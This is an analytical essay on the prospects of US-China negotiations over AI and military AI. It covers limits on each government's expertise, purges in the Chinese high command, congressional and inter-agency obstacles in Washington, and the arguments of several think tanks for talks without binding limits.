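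Neither government fully understands the most advanced models, because private companies build them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let CAISI test their models, but they do so voluntarily. The June order encourages but does not require companies to give the government up to 30 days' access before a release. Asia Society calls the result an "expertise-authority gap", because the people who know how to test models are not the ones with power. It finds the same gap in China, where the army, the security ministries and several regulators all have an interest in AI, but no body has clear authority to assess the risks of advanced models.

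Singer would have the US government work closely with AI companies, which could help officials avoid revealing secrets by accident, but he would have it remember that the companies have their own interests. He would not let either side in the talks explain how it tries to make models disclose sensitive data, or share specialist biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous.

Companies are a less satisfactory answer for military AI. A contractor may know its targeting software better than any diplomat, but it can't promise how an army will use the software, and a limit on such systems could reduce its sales. Contact with China has also become politically riskier for the industry since the Nvidia scandal. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) quoted a prediction that the scandal would "be in the room" in Shenzhen. However, AsiaOne reported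 that Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had not discussed the spying allegations.

### Party control and purges in China

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party rather than the state, so the foreign ministry can't give it orders and may not know what it is doing. In January 2011 the Chinese air force made the first publicly known flight of a new stealth fighter while the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, was in Beijing. Gates asked President Hu Jintao about it and got the impression that the civilians in the room had not known. Xi has since tightened his control of the armed forces, so he is less likely to be surprised, but his diplomats may not know any more than they did before.

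Xi has also removed many of the officers whom Americans had got to know. In June 2024 the Communist Party expelled Wei Fenghe, who refused Lloyd Austin's call in 2023, and Li Shangfu, his successor as defence minister. General Zhang Youxia, then China's most senior officer, met Biden's national security adviser in Beijing in August 2024 and came under investigation in January 2026. By then, only Xi and one general remained of the seven members appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022.

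Turnover on this scale makes a long negotiation difficult. If, hypothetically, the chief Chinese negotiator had a one-in-three chance of losing his post each year and the American a one-in-four chance, there would be a one-in-eight chance that both were still in their posts after three years. The talks that led to the 1987 missile treaty took six years. A Chinese officer who has watched his superiors disappear may also think it safer not to say anything that could later be called a leak.

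The purges have not stopped routine contact, though. Both the maritime safety talks and the crisis communications group met in November 2026. And if Xi wanted a limit on military AI, a high command he had thoroughly remade probably could not resist him.

### Congress and rival agencies in Washington

Trump has less freedom than Xi to accept a limit. A 1961 law bars the government from agreeing to limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or an act of Congress, and a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. This rule would almost certainly cover a cap on autonomous drones, but probably not a pledge to keep humans involved, because such a pledge doesn't limit any weapons. That is one reason a president can make one at a summit.

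Senators can also demand concessions in return for their votes. Barack Obama won approval for New START in 2010, by 71 votes to 26, after promising about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear weapons complex. An AI treaty might pass only with a large increase in spending on whatever it did not limit.

Pressure in the current Congress is mostly for tougher competition. MacCarthy and Schonander note that some members want strict new limits on chip sales to China and on access to American technology in other countries' data centres, but that these members could still support cooperation on AI safety. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new chip restrictions and shifting politics in Washington among the threats to the détente with Beijing.

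Agencies compete too. According to Asia Society, the Office of the National Cyber Director made a "major power play" to lead on advanced models, even though the National Security Agency has much more influence and CAISI has more expertise in testing. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led the AI discussions at the G20 in September, while Bessent led those with China. The two have also differed over chip restrictions, though Bessent played this down after Shenzhen, telling CNBC that everyone was "committed to following President Trump's instructions."

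A Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder which of these officials spoke for the government, and whether an offer from one would hold if the others objected. Officials in the administration reportedly also disagreed about the military memorandum on crisis communication, even though it doesn't limit anything.

### The political cost of appearing to concede

When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An American official who proposed a joint inspectorate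 for data centres would have to explain how it differed from the kind of control Kratsios had rejected.

Xi doesn't face voters, and outsiders know little about arguments inside the party. But he has told the country for years that it must not give in to foreign pressure, so a cap that left China behind would be awkward for him too. China may have omitted the military commitment from its account of Shenzhen for this reason, or Beijing may simply not have agreed with Bessent's version of it.

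Leaders with a reputation for toughness can sometimes make concessions that would ruin other leaders politically. The Senate approved Ronald Reagan's missile treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, but never voted on the SALT II treaty that Jimmy Carter signed in 1979. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and Reagan's anti-communist record both had a lot to do with the difference. Sun sees a similar opportunity in Trump's wish to present himself as a peace president. This would help only if Trump wanted to limit military AI, and he has shown much more interest in nuclear cuts.

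### The case for talking without signing anything

The R Street Institute welcomes talks with China but opposes any binding agreement. It argues that a rival can defeat an agreement by leaving openly, as Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty, or by staying in and cheating, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention, and that both times the countries that kept their word fell behind. It thinks the problem would be worse with AI, because nobody can measure AI capability as navies measured tonnage, and a lawful research programme looks the same as a forbidden one.

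The naval example is weaker than it sounds. Japan gave two years' notice of its withdrawal, and the United States had not built all the ships that the naval treaties allowed because Congress would not pay for them. The treaty therefore does not fully explain the state of the American fleet.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a more troubling example. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. The deception harmed the United States less than it might have, because Washington had already decided in 1969 that it didn't want biological weapons. Because the United States does want drones, a rival that cheated on a drone treaty could gain far more.

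R Street's argument is strongest against limits on software. R Street overlooks chips and large data centres, which are the closest AI equivalent to warship tonnage. It also doesn't weigh the risks of cheating against the risks of having no limits. Still, it accepts a broader range of aims than its paper's title suggests, including crisis channels and building towards a consensus about AI-enabled military systems.

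MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, reach a similar position for a different reason. They worry less about cheating than about asking too much of two governments that don't trust each other. They recommend "parallel" action, an idea they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which neither country can cheat because neither has promised the other anything.

They would send senior officials together with technical experts. They worried about a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership committee. He would bring political authority but might turn a technical exchange into a political one. Parallel action, however, works only for precautions a country would take alone. A state may well test its own models more carefully without a promise from its rival, but it is unlikely to give up 1,000 drones without one.

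### Replies from CNAS and Carnegie

Critics say that diplomacy encourages accommodation to Beijing. CNAS replies that talks are also a way to deliver firm messages. American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts how the United States would respond to particular behaviour, which might deter it. CNAS concedes that China has a poor record of keeping promises, such as the 2015 agreement on cybersecurity, but argues that the rest of the world would blame Beijing if China walked out of talks on military AI.

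CNAS also calls military AI "the most tractable issue" in the field, which is almost the opposite of Sun's advice. It reasons that both countries want to avoid an accidental war, whereas their companies compete for the same customers, and distrust over COVID-19 and China's surveillance of dissidents hinders talks about misuse. CNAS considers whether the two countries' interests overlap, while Sun considers how much each would have to reveal. Rules for a collision between uncrewed boats would serve both countries' interests and require them to reveal little. A limit on targeting software might also serve both countries' interests, but it would require them to reveal far too much.

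Singer argues that talks can still be useful after Geneva because China has since begun to take extreme risks more seriously. He notes that Shanghai AI Lab has run its own safety evaluations, with results that an Anthropic co-founder found similar to his company's. Singer would use new talks to compare testing methods, and he rejects both a "chips for safety" trade and a grand bargain to end the competition. His evidence supports talks about civilian models, but it is of little use for judging the PLA, which did not run those evaluations.

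R Street, MacCarthy and Schonander, CNAS and Singer disagree about how much to discuss with China. Together they give American officials several good reasons to talk, but none of them proposes a cap on military AI.

### Whether China has used talks to stall or win concessions

There is good evidence that China has tried to win concessions through AI talks, but none that it has succeeded. China's own account of the Geneva meeting records its objections to American restrictions, and Singer says the Chinese delegates wanted export controls lifted. The United States refused to negotiate over the controls in 2024 and tightened them three days before the Shenzhen summit.

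Both sides made concessions in the trade truce after Busan, as is usual in trade talks. This suggests a risk in holding AI talks under the same mechanism, because a negotiator who needs a quick tariff deal may be tempted to soften a position on AI to get it. There is no public evidence that Bessent has done so.

China's habit of cancelling talks in protest shows that Beijing treats its attendance as something valuable it can withhold. The cancellations are not evidence for the more serious charge that Beijing uses talks to slow American weapons programmes while it catches up.

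There is little evidence of stalling. The AI talks started about ten weeks later than Bessent had predicted, but no source blames China in particular. Quartz (2026) reported that in July the two governments still hadn't settled the dates, participants or agenda. The talks didn't hold up American weapons either. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, four days after Xi went home.
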